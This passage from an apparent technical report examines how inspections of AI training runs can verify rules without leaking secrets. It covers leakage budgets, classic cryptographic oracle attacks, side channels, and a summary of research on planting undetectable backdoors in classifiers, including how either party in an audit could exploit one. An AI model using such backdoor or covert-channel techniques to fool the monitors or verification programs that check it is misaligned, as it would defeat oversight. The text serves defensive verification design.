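The trial is decent evidence that short answers can support a useful audit, but it did not test the privacy protection. The computer had no suitable enclave, so Rowstron emulated the hardware. The auditor also sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so an outside company received parts of the code even though the inspector learned little. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and describes an alternative that runs a smaller model entirely inside the enclave. A developer with a secret training run would need that version, or an enclave large enough to run a frontier model.

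Counting "unsure" and "error" is correct because an inspector could word a question so that each of the four answers stands for a different value of a secret. A bound that counted only "true" and "false" would be half as large as it should be.

However, the limit applies to one session. In seven of the 21 audits, the inspector's agent asked more than 40 questions, with a maximum of 54. If an audit is one session, those seven exceeded the standard budget. If each broad question is a separate session, the allowance for a full audit is 400 bits. Rowstron is right that 80 bits is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key, but three sessions could reveal 240 bits and leave only 65,536 keys to try. The developer can prevent this by refusing to sign another ticket, but the budget has to cover all sessions together.

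The calculation also counts only the answers. Single questions about the prototype's own code took between 16 and 126 seconds. If an inspector could reliably distinguish eight durations, timing could reveal up to 3 more bits per question, or 120 bits per session, more than the answers themselves. Rowstron suggests a constant response time but did not build it, and relies partly on random network delays. The inspector also receives signatures and a copy of the encrypted log, whose length may roughly indicate how much the auditor read.

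The bound also doesn't control which 80 bits the inspector gets. Like the 100-bit cap considered earlier, it protects the weights but not the small secrets. A single session could reveal just enough to cover both the architecture and the optimiser settings, if the inspector asked perfectly efficient questions and the auditor was willing to answer them. Even with true-or-false answers, 40 questions would be enough for nearly all of the architecture. Rowstron mentions a simple extension in which the developer approves each question before the auditor answers it. For secrets this small, that approval would protect the developer more than the 40-question limit does.

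## Limiting repeated questions

An inspector who may choose the limit X in the question "did the run use X operations or more?" can use binary search to find the run's compute to two significant digits with only eight or nine answers. The inspector picks the X that splits the remaining candidates in half, keeps the half that fits the answer, and repeats. The table shows this search for the example run, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The search starts with the 270 two-digit values between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷.

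| X | Answer | Values still possible | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 × 10²⁵ | no | 1.0 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 135 |
| 7.7 × 10²⁴ | yes | 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 68 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | yes | 2.1 to 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 34 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | 3.8 to 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 17 |
| 4.6 × 10²⁵ | no | 3.8 to 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| 4.2 × 10²⁵ | no | 3.8 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| 4.0 × 10²⁵ | no | 3.8 or 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
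| 3.9 × 10²⁵ | no | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1 |

Eight questions settle 242 of the 270 values, and the other 28 need a ninth. A third digit would take about three more.

Rowstron describes the same attack on the language-model auditor. An inspector asks whether the first bit of a key is 1, then the second, and so on, recovering a secret of L bits in L questions. At one question per second, recovering the weights would take 6.5 trillion questions and about 205,000 years, but an inspector could recover the compute figure in an afternoon.

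### Error messages that gave away encrypted text

In cryptography, one-bit answers can help an attacker read encrypted messages. With RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. RSA treats a message as a large number m. An eavesdropper who has recorded the encrypted form of m can turn it into a valid encryption of m × s, for any chosen s, without knowing m.

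In *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, Bleichenbacher (1998) used this property against servers that returned an error when a decrypted message had the wrong format. The standard required the first two bytes to be 00 and 02. If the server accepted an altered message, the attacker knew that the remainder of m × s divided by the public key's modulus lay in a narrow range, and could rule out every m that would put the remainder outside that range. The attacker then used the remaining candidates to choose the next s, and repeated the process until only one m remained.

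Nearly all altered messages fail the format test, so the attack needs many attempts. Bleichenbacher estimated about a million for a 1,024-bit key, most of them to find the first few messages that the server accepts. In tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million attempts.

In SSL 3.0, a protocol for secure internet connections, the server sent its error message before a strong authentication step that an attacker could not pass, so the attacker got the bit without having to pass it. Of three SSL servers that Hal Finney examined for Bleichenbacher, two leaked the bit. It was understandable to think the error message harmless, partly because of the authentication step and partly because the known attack seemed impractical. Cryptographers knew that RSA was weak against someone who could submit messages and receive full decryptions, but no sensible server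 offers that service. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* describes such active attackers as generally viewed as a theoretical issue.

The next version of the standard introduced a padding scheme with a built-in integrity check and described chosen-ciphertext attacks as ineffective against it. It also specified the same error message for both steps at which decryption could fail. Manger (2001), in *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)*, showed that an attacker who could still tell the two failures apart would need far fewer attempts than before. A failure at the earlier step means the decrypted number is too large. If the attacker chooses the multiples well, each answer roughly halves the remaining range, as in the search for the compute figure. About 1,100 queries are enough for a 1,024-bit key and about 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key.

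Identical error messages were a fragile defence. Manger pointed out that server logs often record the exact error, that the two failures take different amounts of time, and that a stray full stop in one message could distinguish them. Kudelski Security's *Breaking RSA OAEP with Manger’s attack* (2018) notes that an attack called ROBOT showed Bleichenbacher's older attack was still a concern 19 years after his paper.

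Vaudenay (2002), in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, extended the idea to block ciphers, which encrypt a message in blocks of, for example, eight bytes. The sender pads the last block with n bytes of value n. In the common CBC mode, the receiver decrypts each block and combines the result with the previous encrypted block, so changing a byte in the previous block predictably changes the matching byte of the decrypted text. The attacker puts a made-up block before the target block and varies its last byte until the receiver accepts the padding. The decrypted text then most likely ends in a single padding byte of value 1, and the attacker can use this to calculate the original last byte. The attacker recovers the other bytes in the same way, with an average of 128 attempts per byte, or 1,024 for an eight-byte block.

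An authentication code does not prevent this attack in TLS, the successor to SSL. The code should expose any altered message, but the sender adds the padding after calculating it, so the receiver has to deal with the padding first. IPsec, which protects internet traffic at a lower level, sends no error message. It discards the bad message and adds a line to a log for auditors. Vaudenay thought an attacker could still reasonably hope to extract the bit by watching whether the receiver stayed inactive or the auditor reacted.

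Manger's attack gains about 0.9 bits per query, Vaudenay's about 1/16 of a bit, and Bleichenbacher's about 1/1,000 of a bit, all below the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no answer. The attacks worked despite these low yields because a server will answer a great many queries.

### How far the comparison holds

An inspector can't ask a million questions when each check takes minutes or hours and people are watching. The attacks on encryption also work by altering the secret message and observing the result. Once a developer has committed to the weights and data by hash, nobody can multiply the weights by a chosen number and submit them for another verdict.

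These obstacles protect large secrets well, but they do little for small ones such as the compute figure. Finding that figure requires no change to the secret, because choosing X has the same effect as choosing the multiplier s. It also takes so few questions that slow checks would not prevent it. Human review helps more, since anyone who saw the eight limits in the table one after another would ask what they were for. But the same questions could come from several agencies over several years, each with a plausible policy reason. The regulator in the opening example carried out two steps of a binary search, perhaps unintentionally, by testing an old run against a tighter limit.

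### Bits from failed checks

A check that breaks down also gives the inspector information if the inspector can influence when that happens. Some cryptographic protocols deliberately accept this leak to save computation. Two parties can use a garbled circuit to compute a joint result from their private inputs. One party encrypts every step of the computation, and the other carries out the steps without seeing the values. This takes fairly little computation if both follow the rules, but the first party could prepare an incorrect circuit, and ruling that out takes a lot of computation.

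*Efficiency Tradeoffs for Malicious Two-Party Computation* (Mohassel and Franklin, 2006) proposed running the computation twice, with the parties swapping roles, and then secretly comparing the results. If the results differ, both parties stop. For a circuit that compares two 32-bit numbers, this "dual execution" needs 2,184 basic encryptions. One of the paper's more secure designs needs 43,530 to reduce the chance of undetected cheating to 1 in 1,000.

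This saving lets a cheat learn one bit about the other party's secret. The cheat can prepare a circuit that goes wrong only if the secret has a certain property, and the comparison then reveals whether it does. Huang, Katz and Evans (2012), in *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols*, proved that a cheat can learn at most this one extra bit per run. To gain a full bit on average, the cheat has to choose a property that the secret is equally likely to have or lack, and then the other party detects the cheating half the time. Testing for one unlikely value carries little risk of detection but reveals little unless the guess is right. Huang and colleagues consider it unwise to repeat such a computation many times. *Richer Efficiency/Security Trade-offs in 2PC* later restricted the leak to simple questions about individual gates of the circuit and made it less likely.

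Ending a series of checks permanently at the first failure limits how much it can leak. A series of k checks can then end in only k + 1 ways, because the failure comes at one of the k checks or not at all, so the capacity is log₂(k + 1) bits. For 40 checks this is 5.4 bits, compared with 40 bits if questioning continues after a failure. Vaudenay calls such a system a bomb oracle because it "explodes" after a wrong guess. TLS ends the session after a padding error, which leaves an attacker only a 1-in-256 chance of finding the last byte of a block.

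Deliberate faults, which Cankaya warns about, leak information in the same way. In the proposed system, the developer's and the inspector's computers evaluate the evidence separately, and no result leaves the protected environment unless they agree. Citing Yen and Joye (2000), Cankaya explains that a malicious device can block the result by producing a wrong one. The device can read the developer's secrets first, so whether it blocks the result can reveal any one bit about them.

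Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum fault rate, but choosing it will be difficult because hardware also fails by accident. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, and evaluation software can misjudge an unusual case. A limit below the natural fault rate would lead to constant investigations, while one above it would let a malicious device hide its signals among the accidental faults. Cankaya therefore calls for tests that identify typical false alarms, and for an agreed procedure in which disclosure gradually increases and the fault is finally attributed to either error or malice.

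When setting the rate, it would be a mistake to count only one bit for each fault that occurs, because the timing of a fault carries information too. Suppose an agreement provides for 1,000 checks but stops them at the tenth fault. The number of possible patterns of faults is

Σ C(1000, i) for i from 0 to 10, or about 2.7 × 10²³,

where C(1000, i) is the number of ways to place i faults among 1,000 checks. The capacity is log₂ of this number, which is 78 bits. The two sides could reduce it to 3.5 bits by completing all the checks before releasing anything, and then reporting only the number of faults, from zero to "ten or more".

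### Refusals

A developer who reviews each question can refuse the dangerous ones, but a refusal also reveals information if it depends on the secret. Database researchers have studied this problem as query auditing. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe an auditor that considers each new query together with all earlier answers and returns either the true answer or "denied". Methods exist for checking a finished list of answers for breaches, but Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in 2005 that an auditor cannot simply apply them to queries as they arrive, because the denials may leak information.

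Suppose the two verdicts in the opening example have narrowed the compute figure to five values, from 3.5 to 3.9 × 10²⁵. The developer refuses any question whose true answer would leave fewer than three. The inspector asks whether the run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations or more. If the true answer were no, three values would remain (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) and the developer would answer. The inspector can therefore infer from a refusal that the answer is yes, which leaves only 3.8 and 3.9, the outcome the developer was trying to prevent.

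Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse by looking only at the question and the earlier answers, both of which the inspector already knows. In the example, one of the two possible answers would leave too few values, so the developer refuses whatever the truth is. The inspector could have predicted the refusal, so learns nothing from it. The disadvantage is that the developer also refuses questions whose true answers would have been harmless. A developer can approximate this method by having staff who do not know the secret figures decide which questions to accept.

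### Questions fixed in advance and budgets that last

The two sides can also agree on the questions before training begins. If the inspector must name nine compute limits in advance and spreads them evenly over the 270 values, the answers can only place the run in one of ten groups of 27 values. This reveals 3.3 bits, whereas nine questions can reveal all 8.1 if the inspector chooses each one after seeing the previous answers. An inspector who fixes the limits in advance would need to include all 269 boundaries between neighbouring values to be sure of finding the exact figure.

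Fixing the list of questions in advance is not enough if it may contain any kind of question. The inspector could number the 270 values in binary and ask for each of the nine digits of the run's number, which would reveal the figure without adapting any question to earlier answers. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) proves a general version of this: with no limit on the number of questions, a fixed list can extract as much information as adaptive questioning. The fixed list needs to be at most *n* times as long, where *n* is the number of different questions available. A short list therefore protects the developer only if its questions are of a restricted type, such as comparisons with a legal limit.

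Fixed questions also make cheating easier. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to examine old records with new software, because a cheat would then have to predict which tricks future software will miss. One compromise would let the tests for hidden violations improve over time, with a fresh review of each new program. A stricter compute limit, however, would apply only to runs that start after it takes effect, so the regulator in the opening example would never have received its second answer.

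A limit on the number of questions should cover all questions about a secret, whoever asks them. If three agencies may each ask three questions about a run's compute, they can share their nine answers and find the whole figure. New models may also reuse an old architecture or data mixture, so questions about a later run can exhaust the limit for a secret that the developer first protected years earlier.

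A budget that lasts for years creates a different risk. The developer knows how many questions the inspector has asked, so once none are left, it can break the rules without being checked until the budget is renewed. An inspector should therefore save some questions for the end of the period.

### One verdict for many samples

Some inspections consist of thousands of small checks. The inspector might want to examine randomly chosen batches of training data for code that breaks into computers, for example. If a share v of the batches violates the rule, n random samples all miss the violation with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, as in the earlier formula for inspecting chips. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad batch, this must be no more than 0.05, so

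n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − v).

With a violation rate of 0.1%, n is 2,995 samples. In the example run, 0.1% of the data is 15.6 billion tokens. The total number of batches hardly affects n as long as it is much larger than the sample.

If the protected computer releases a verdict for every sample, the 3,000 verdicts can leak up to 3,000 bits, which is 30 times the 100-bit limit considered earlier. If it instead releases one overall verdict, a pass only if every sample passes, it can leak at most one bit. The chance of detection stays at 95%, because one bad batch is enough to produce a fail. An honest developer would reveal little through 3,000 separate passes that everyone expected, but a test whose results secretly depend on something other than the rule could reveal much more.

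With a combined verdict, a more thorough inspection leaks no extra information. Finding a violation rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples, and the verdict still carries at most one bit. But the inspector must not be able to choose the samples. An inspector who tested 3,000 batches and then retested all but one could learn from a fail followed by a pass that the omitted batch was bad. The samples should therefore be random, and any repeat of the check has to count against the leakage budget.

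The cost of combining the verdicts is that a fail no longer shows where the fault lies. The inspector can't tell whether one batch failed or all of them did, which may be the difference between a misfiled document and a deliberate programme. The developer can repeat the tests privately and find out, but has every reason to offer an innocent explanation. The two sides could agree to release a little more:

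| Output for 3,000 samples | Possible outputs | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict for each sample | 2³⁰⁰⁰ | 3,000 bits |
| The position of the first failure, if any | 3,001 | 11.6 bits |
| Which tenth of the samples contains the first failure, if any | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| One combined verdict | 2 | 1 bit |

An inspector with only the combined verdict could also locate a bad batch by repeatedly halving the sample and asking for a verdict on one half, which would take up to 12 more questions. Cankaya suggests that the system could point to the hashes of the suspicious data when it finds a violation, and otherwise disclose almost nothing. This seems sensible, provided the inspector cannot cause a fail on purpose.

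A combined verdict also raises the chance of a false alarm. If hardware noise makes one honest sample in 10,000 fail, a check of 3,000 samples will wrongly fail 26% of the time. The two sides can reduce false alarms by allowing one failed sample and testing more samples. If they test about 4,750 samples and the check fails only when two or more of them fail, it still has a 95% chance of detecting a violation rate of 0.1%, and the false alarm rate drops to about 8%.

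## Reviewing the inspector's verification program

Suppose the inspector wants to check that the training data contains no code for breaking into computers. The verification program picks 3,000 batches at random, scores how closely each resembles such code, and returns "fail" if any score is above 0.9. Somewhere in its several thousand lines, the program also opens a checkpoint, supposedly to look up the vocabulary, and counts the model's layers. If there are more than 100, it lowers the threshold to 0.2, which ordinary networking code can exceed. The example model fails because it has 126 layers, while a model with 80 layers and the same data would pass.

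An inspector who thinks a real violation is unlikely can now conclude that the model has more than 100 layers, even though the verdict carried no more than the agreed one bit. Whoever writes the program can make that bit reveal any yes-or-no fact the program can compute from the files it reads.

This version of the trick is clumsy because the developer knows the data is clean and would dispute the result. A more careful inspector would propose a vaguer rule that makes either verdict look defensible.

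### Running someone else's program on secret data

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs another party's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. In an inspection, the developer is the customer and the inspector owns the program. Lampson points out that a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign of it, unlike one that does its job badly and produces wrong outputs.

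A program can leak confidential data by storing it until the program's owner next calls the program, writing it to a file, or sending it in a message. It can also signal the data by opening and closing files in a pattern that another program can detect, or by varying how heavily it loads the machine. It can also encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.

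The inspector has to see the verdict, just as a vendor has to see the bill. Lampson's solution is to let the customer determine whatever goes into such a channel. For a bill, the vendor can publish its prices so that the customer can calculate the amount in advance and turn down an order if the amount is wrong. A developer can't choose its own verdict, but if the rule is precise enough, it can calculate the correct verdict beforehand. A different result then shows that something is wrong with the program or the developer's records.

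Later systems block most of the other routes. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) deals with cases such as a gene-testing company that processes a customer's data with Amazon's machine-learning service, when none of the three trusts the others with its secrets. Each company's program runs inside an enclave, in a sandbox that restricts what the program can do. Once a program has read the customer's data, it loses access to the network and to permanent storage. It sees each input once, and Ryoan then clears its memory. Ryoan also pads or cuts the output to a length that depends only on the length of the input. These guarantees require everyone to trust Ryoan and the processor, and they don't cover signals sent through the processor's hardware or the program's running time.

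Replaying a training run requires much more software, including chip drivers and training libraries from many suppliers. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) argue in *IOValve* that users have effectively no basis for trusting all this code, so their system confines entire machines. A small separate computer on the network card handles all traffic. It sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals, with dummy data when there is nothing to send, so an observer on the network sees the same pattern whatever the software does. Fine-tuning (further training) of Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights took 2.1% to 4.1% longer under this system. The design assumes that the hardware and the building are secure, and it doesn't guarantee that the computation is correct.

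Neither system would have stopped the layer-counting program. Both return the result to the owner of the data, so a secret hidden in the result does no harm, but an inspection sends the result to the party that wants the secret. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that Ryoan can't verify that a program does what its supplier claims. Confinement can ensure that information leaves only through the verdict, but the developer still has to find out how the program computes it.

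### Nuclear information barriers

Arms-control researchers met the same difficulty with nuclear warheads, because the measurements that best confirm a warhead is genuine can also reveal its design. In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988) imagined an impartial inspector who searches a vehicle thoroughly, reports in a single bit whether it contains contraband, and then forgets the visit. Sastre proposed replacing this inspector with a machine. Specialists call such equipment, together with the procedures for using it, an information barrier.

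Brookhaven built a prototype of CIVET in the early 1990s. A germanium detector measured an object's gamma rays, and a custom computer analysed the measurements and displayed only non-sensitive results. The laboratory used CIVET on warheads and warhead components in exercises and demonstrations for the US Department of Energy, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999).

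The designers left out parts that would be hard to check. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes the computer as having no operating system and no memory except on four removable cards. One card held the program, and another, supplied by the inspecting side, held check codes for it. The computer compared each word of the program with its check code before running it, and stopped if they didn't match.

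Sastre also planned who would hold the equipment at each stage. Inspectors probably lose little if they discover cheating a few days late, but a leaked design secret is lost to the host immediately and for good. The host therefore keeps the machine before the measurement and can take it apart to look for hidden transmitters. Afterwards, the inspectors take it home, check it for tampering, and accept the result only if they find none.

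A Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics studied the design with Brookhaven. The team liked its simple hardware, its documentation and its lack of an operating system. They worried that someone might alter the program so that it gave a false result when it detected a hidden signal, such as a radioactive label on the object. They also could not obtain descriptions of some commercial software that CIVET relied on, including Microsoft's compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions.

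The electronics remained the hardest part to trust. Vanier and colleagues suggested picking chips at random from a large batch and destroying some to examine their insides. But Cankaya mentions a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that even an electron microscope would have had great difficulty finding. TRIS, another American information barrier, used custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. According to Cankaya, three decades of research have produced no electronics that both sides can trust, except extremely minimal chips.

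One response is to avoid electronics where possible. I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* reports that a team led by Areg Danagoulian at MIT designed a warhead test that hides the secret information by physical means, reasoning that "you can't hack physics". This doesn't help much with AI, because the weights and training data are already digital.

### From a written rule to an approved program

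CIVET's approach to software is easier to apply to AI training. Sastre wanted each inspection to test an unambiguous statement, such as "there are no more than 7 nuclear warheads in this can", and expected the decision rules to need the most thought. For the example run, the statement might be that training used fewer than 4 × 10²⁵ operations, counting six operations per weight per token. Before anyone writes code, the two sides have to settle questions such as whether abandoned attempts count and what happens if a checkpoint is missing. Otherwise the programmer will decide, and each decision could make the verdict depend on something other than the agreed statement.

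The program should be the shortest one that tests the statement, and it should receive only the files it needs. A data test doesn't need a checkpoint, and without one it can't count the layers. A compute test is harder to restrict because it may need the model's dimensions to calculate the total number of weights. Reviewers then need to confirm that the layer count affects the verdict only through that total, so that any two runs with the same total get the same verdict.

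The developer can test the program on invented runs that have equal totals but different numbers of layers. For short programs, formal verification is stronger because it proves mathematically that the property holds for every possible input. As an example of a program small enough to verify this way, Cankaya cites a security device with 3,543 lines of hardware code.

Thresholds should be fixed in the approved program so that the inspector can't adjust them during a check. Sastre wanted CIVET to use soldered connections inside and have no knobs on its front panel. If an inspector of AI training is allowed to enter a single 32-bit number at the start of a check, the developer has in effect approved about 4.3 billion programs, one for each possible value.

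Random sampling does need one such number, a seed that determines which batches the program examines. If the inspector chose the seed, the program could contain a trick that only one secret seed triggers. A developer who tested a billion 64-bit seeds would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding it. But if the developer chose the seed, it could steer the sample away from forbidden data. Instead, each side can pick a random number and give the other its hash. Both then reveal their numbers, and the program combines them into the seed. The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

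The two sides also have to make sure the machine runs the code they read. Vanier and colleagues recommend that each side compile the source separately with the same compiler version and compare the results byte by byte. A match rules out a swapped program, but a corrupt compiler may give both sides the same corrupt result.

Any later change creates a new program, which needs its own review and its own share of the leakage budget. This includes bug fixes, since running two versions on the same model is like testing it against two limits.

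### Joint authors or a neutral one

Sastre wanted both countries to negotiate and test the software together. If they write it jointly, each side knows the reason for every line, and neither can easily complain later about a rule it helped to write. But both teams have motives to sabotage the work. The inspector's programmers might plant a leak, and the developer's might leave a gap that a future violation could exploit. Even without sabotage, the developer's programmers would learn what the test looks for.

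A neutral author, such as a laboratory in a third country, has less reason to do either. But it would be an obvious target for both countries' intelligence services, so neither side could safely skip its own review, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

The two sides would probably do better to write the rule together and the programs separately. Cankaya's system would have at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party, and they must agree on a result. If all three sets ran the layer-counting program, they would agree on its verdict. But if each party wrote its own program from the agreed rule, the inspector's program would return "fail" for the example model, the other two would return "pass", and the system would give no verdict.

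The missing verdict could still reveal a bit, so it should count towards the limit on faults. The parties can find many honest disagreements beforehand by running all three programs on public models.

### Classifiers and language models

This review depends on people being able to read the program. Nobody can write a short, exact definition of code for breaking into computers, so the scoring step in the data test would probably use a classifier, a model trained on examples to sort inputs into categories. Reviewers can read the code that runs the classifier, but the classifier's behaviour depends on weights that mean little to them.

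Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is a problem in principle as well as in practice. A backdoor lets someone with a secret key change a classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company can then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the loan amount.

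One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Roughly speaking, the altered classifier gives its normal answer unless the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, reviewers who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find any input on which the altered and original classifiers give different answers. Reviewers who can see inside the classifier might find the part that checks signatures.

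The backdoor in the second construction is undetectable even to reviewers who have the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. Telling them apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the proof rules out a general test that could clear any classifier, though it doesn't show that every backdoor in a modern language model is undetectable.

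Either side of an inspection could exploit a backdoor in the classifier. An inspector who supplied the classifier could publish web pages containing the trigger. If a scan of the whole dataset then returned a fail, that would suggest the developer had collected those pages. A developer who supplied the classifier could make small changes to forbidden text so that the text passed.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences against backdoors. A little further training may not help, since their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the triggering changes are and the attacker hasn't prepared for the noise. Verifying the training is more promising, if the trainer can't choose the random numbers. For a small classifier, the two sides could agree on public training data and a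 joint seed, then each repeat the training to check the result. This doesn't remove a backdoor hidden in the agreed data, and it would be very expensive for a large language model.

A language model as auditor, like the one Rowstron tested, is even harder to review, because it can draw conclusions that nobody programmed. Cankaya describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's Claude, which reads measurements such as a chip's power use, memory use and temperature. In a demonstration, it used them to distinguish training from inference and to classify the model's size. An inspector entitled only to know whether the chip was training or running inference would have to trust that the size classification didn't influence that answer. The system also returns the signals behind its verdict and a confidence level, which could carry another 6.7 bits if given in whole percentages.

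It is safest to give the learned component as little as possible. It could receive one sampled batch at a time, without the checkpoint or settings, and return a single flag to ordinary code that counts flags and applies the limit. A bad classifier could then still leak facts about the data, but not the number of layers. Using one classifier from each side doesn't solve the rest of the problem, because the developer's can block a fail if both must flag a batch, and the inspector's can cause one if either flag is enough. Adding a third classifier and taking a majority vote would at least require two of the three to be corrupt.

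### The cost of a rigid program

The alternative is a fixed list of patterns with no learned components, which reviewers can read but which will miss more violations. The earlier figure of 3,000 samples assumed that the test detects every bad batch it examines. If it detects only one in five, the inspector needs about 15,000 samples.

Extra sampling works only if the misses are accidental. A developer who has read the list can rewrite all the forbidden code to avoid it, and then no number of samples will help. A rigid program is therefore much better suited to checking a compute limit, where rewording the data doesn't help the developer. Cankaya doubts that totals such as training compute are enough to catch covert AI development and considers rules about what a model learned from, or what people use it for, more interesting targets, but short programs test such rules badly.

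Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that this kind of conflict is common in arms control, because more assurance may expose more secrets. How much doubt to accept in order to protect secrets is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive inspection. An AI agreement that relied entirely on short, readable programs might similarly cover compute and leave out the content of the training data.

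## Hiding running time and resource use

A program can leak secrets even if both sides have approved it and it releases only one word. Its running time, the number of chips it uses, the memory it reserves, the power it draws and the data it moves can each be a side channel, an unintended signal that depends on a secret. An observer can measure these signals without breaking into anything. The inspector would often be well placed to do so, especially in a neutral data centre that both sides monitor continuously.

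### Working out a model's size from a replay

At six operations per weight per token, replaying one million tokens of the example run takes

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Hardware that sustains 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as much as eight H100-class chips in a well-tuned run, needs 760 seconds for this, or just under 13 minutes. An observer who knows the number of tokens D and the hardware's speed R can turn the duration T into the number of weights N:

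N = T × R / (6 × D).

The estimate is only as precise as the observer's value for R. Eight of these chips have a theoretical peak of about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training never reaches all of it. If the observer thinks the replay ran at 30% to 50% of the peak, the estimate ranges from 300 to 500 billion weights. The six in the formula may also be wrong. Some replays save memory by computing intermediate values twice, which raises the total to about eight operations per weight per token. An observer who didn't know this would overestimate the model's size by a third.

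An inspector can remove much of this uncertainty by timing a public model of known size on the same cluster. If the cluster runs both models equally efficiently, the ratio of their running times equals the ratio of their sizes. Suppose the inspector began with a range from 10 billion to 1 trillion weights, with each doubling equally likely. Narrowing this to between 300 and 500 billion gives the inspector 3.2 bits of information, and estimating the size to within 2% gives 6.8 bits.

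Published replay times suggest the comparison would work, at least roughly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replays small blocks of fine-tuning inside an enclave. A block of two layers and four training steps took 29.8 seconds for Qwen3-14B and 21.0 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, a ratio of 1.4. With larger blocks the ratio was 1.6. Qwen's layers each have about 1.5 times as many weights, so replay time seems to scale with layer size. However, the paper treats the times only as overhead, and two models are a small sample.

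The volume of data moved can reveal more precise information than the running time. Encryption hides a file's contents but not its length, and dividing the example model's 810 gigabytes by two bytes per weight gives its number of weights, 405 billion.

Memory use gives a cruder estimate of model size. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each weight, including the optimiser's records, or 6.5 terabytes for this model. The eight chips in the timing example would have to load the model in pieces. Holding everything at once would take at least 11 servers with 640 gigabytes of chip memory each. An observer who saw that a job used exactly 11 of these servers could infer that the model had between 400 and 440 billion weights.

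For mixture-of-experts models, running time and memory use reveal different numbers. The model mentioned earlier, which uses 13 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, would replay a million tokens in about 24 seconds on the same hardware, the same time as a dense model with 13 billion weights. But its files and memory use would be as large as those of a dense model with 400 billion weights. An observer who saw both signals would therefore learn both numbers and the ratio between them, which is a design choice that a rival would like to know. The timing estimate is probably less precise than for a dense model, since efficiency also depends on how evenly the tokens are spread over the experts.

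Running time can also depend on the data. If a program stops at the first bad batch, the time shows roughly where that batch is, even if the two sides agreed to release only a combined verdict. The program should test every batch, even after it finds a violation.

### What power readings reveal

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) recorded the built-in power and temperature readings of an NVIDIA A40 chip seven times a second while it ran language models. Any customer sharing such a chip can see these readings without administrator rights. Power rose in steps as a model produced its output, with more steps for models with more layers. A classifier trained on two-minute recordings identified the number of attention heads (parallel parts of the attention mechanism) in nine purpose-built models every time. It identified the correct family for eight public language models from four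 families 89% of the time on average, and other jobs running on the chip hardly reduced this accuracy.

These tests were multiple choice, though. Identifying one of nine known designs reveals at most 3.2 bits, and a secret architecture would not be on the list. The public models had at most about 3 billion weights, and the team let the chip cool to the same temperature before each recording.

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of reconstructing model designs their system had not seen. A graphics chip gives off radio waves whose strength varies with its memory use, which depends on the model's layers. With an antenna up to six metres away, the team identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0%. The attack also worked through walls. They tested five consumer chips running already trained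 models. A hall full of chips working on one training job would be much harder to eavesdrop on, but a few metres of distance is not enough to protect a small replay cluster.

Keeping the running time constant doesn't hide the power use. In *TranScope* (2026), running time varied by no more than 1.2%, while a processor's power use differed by 2.6% to 4.5% between texts that a small language model had been trained on and other texts. The gap grew with the size of the model. This would worry a developer with secret training data, but the paper's classifier experiment compared film reviews with random sequences, which might take different amounts of power to process regardless of what the model was trained on.

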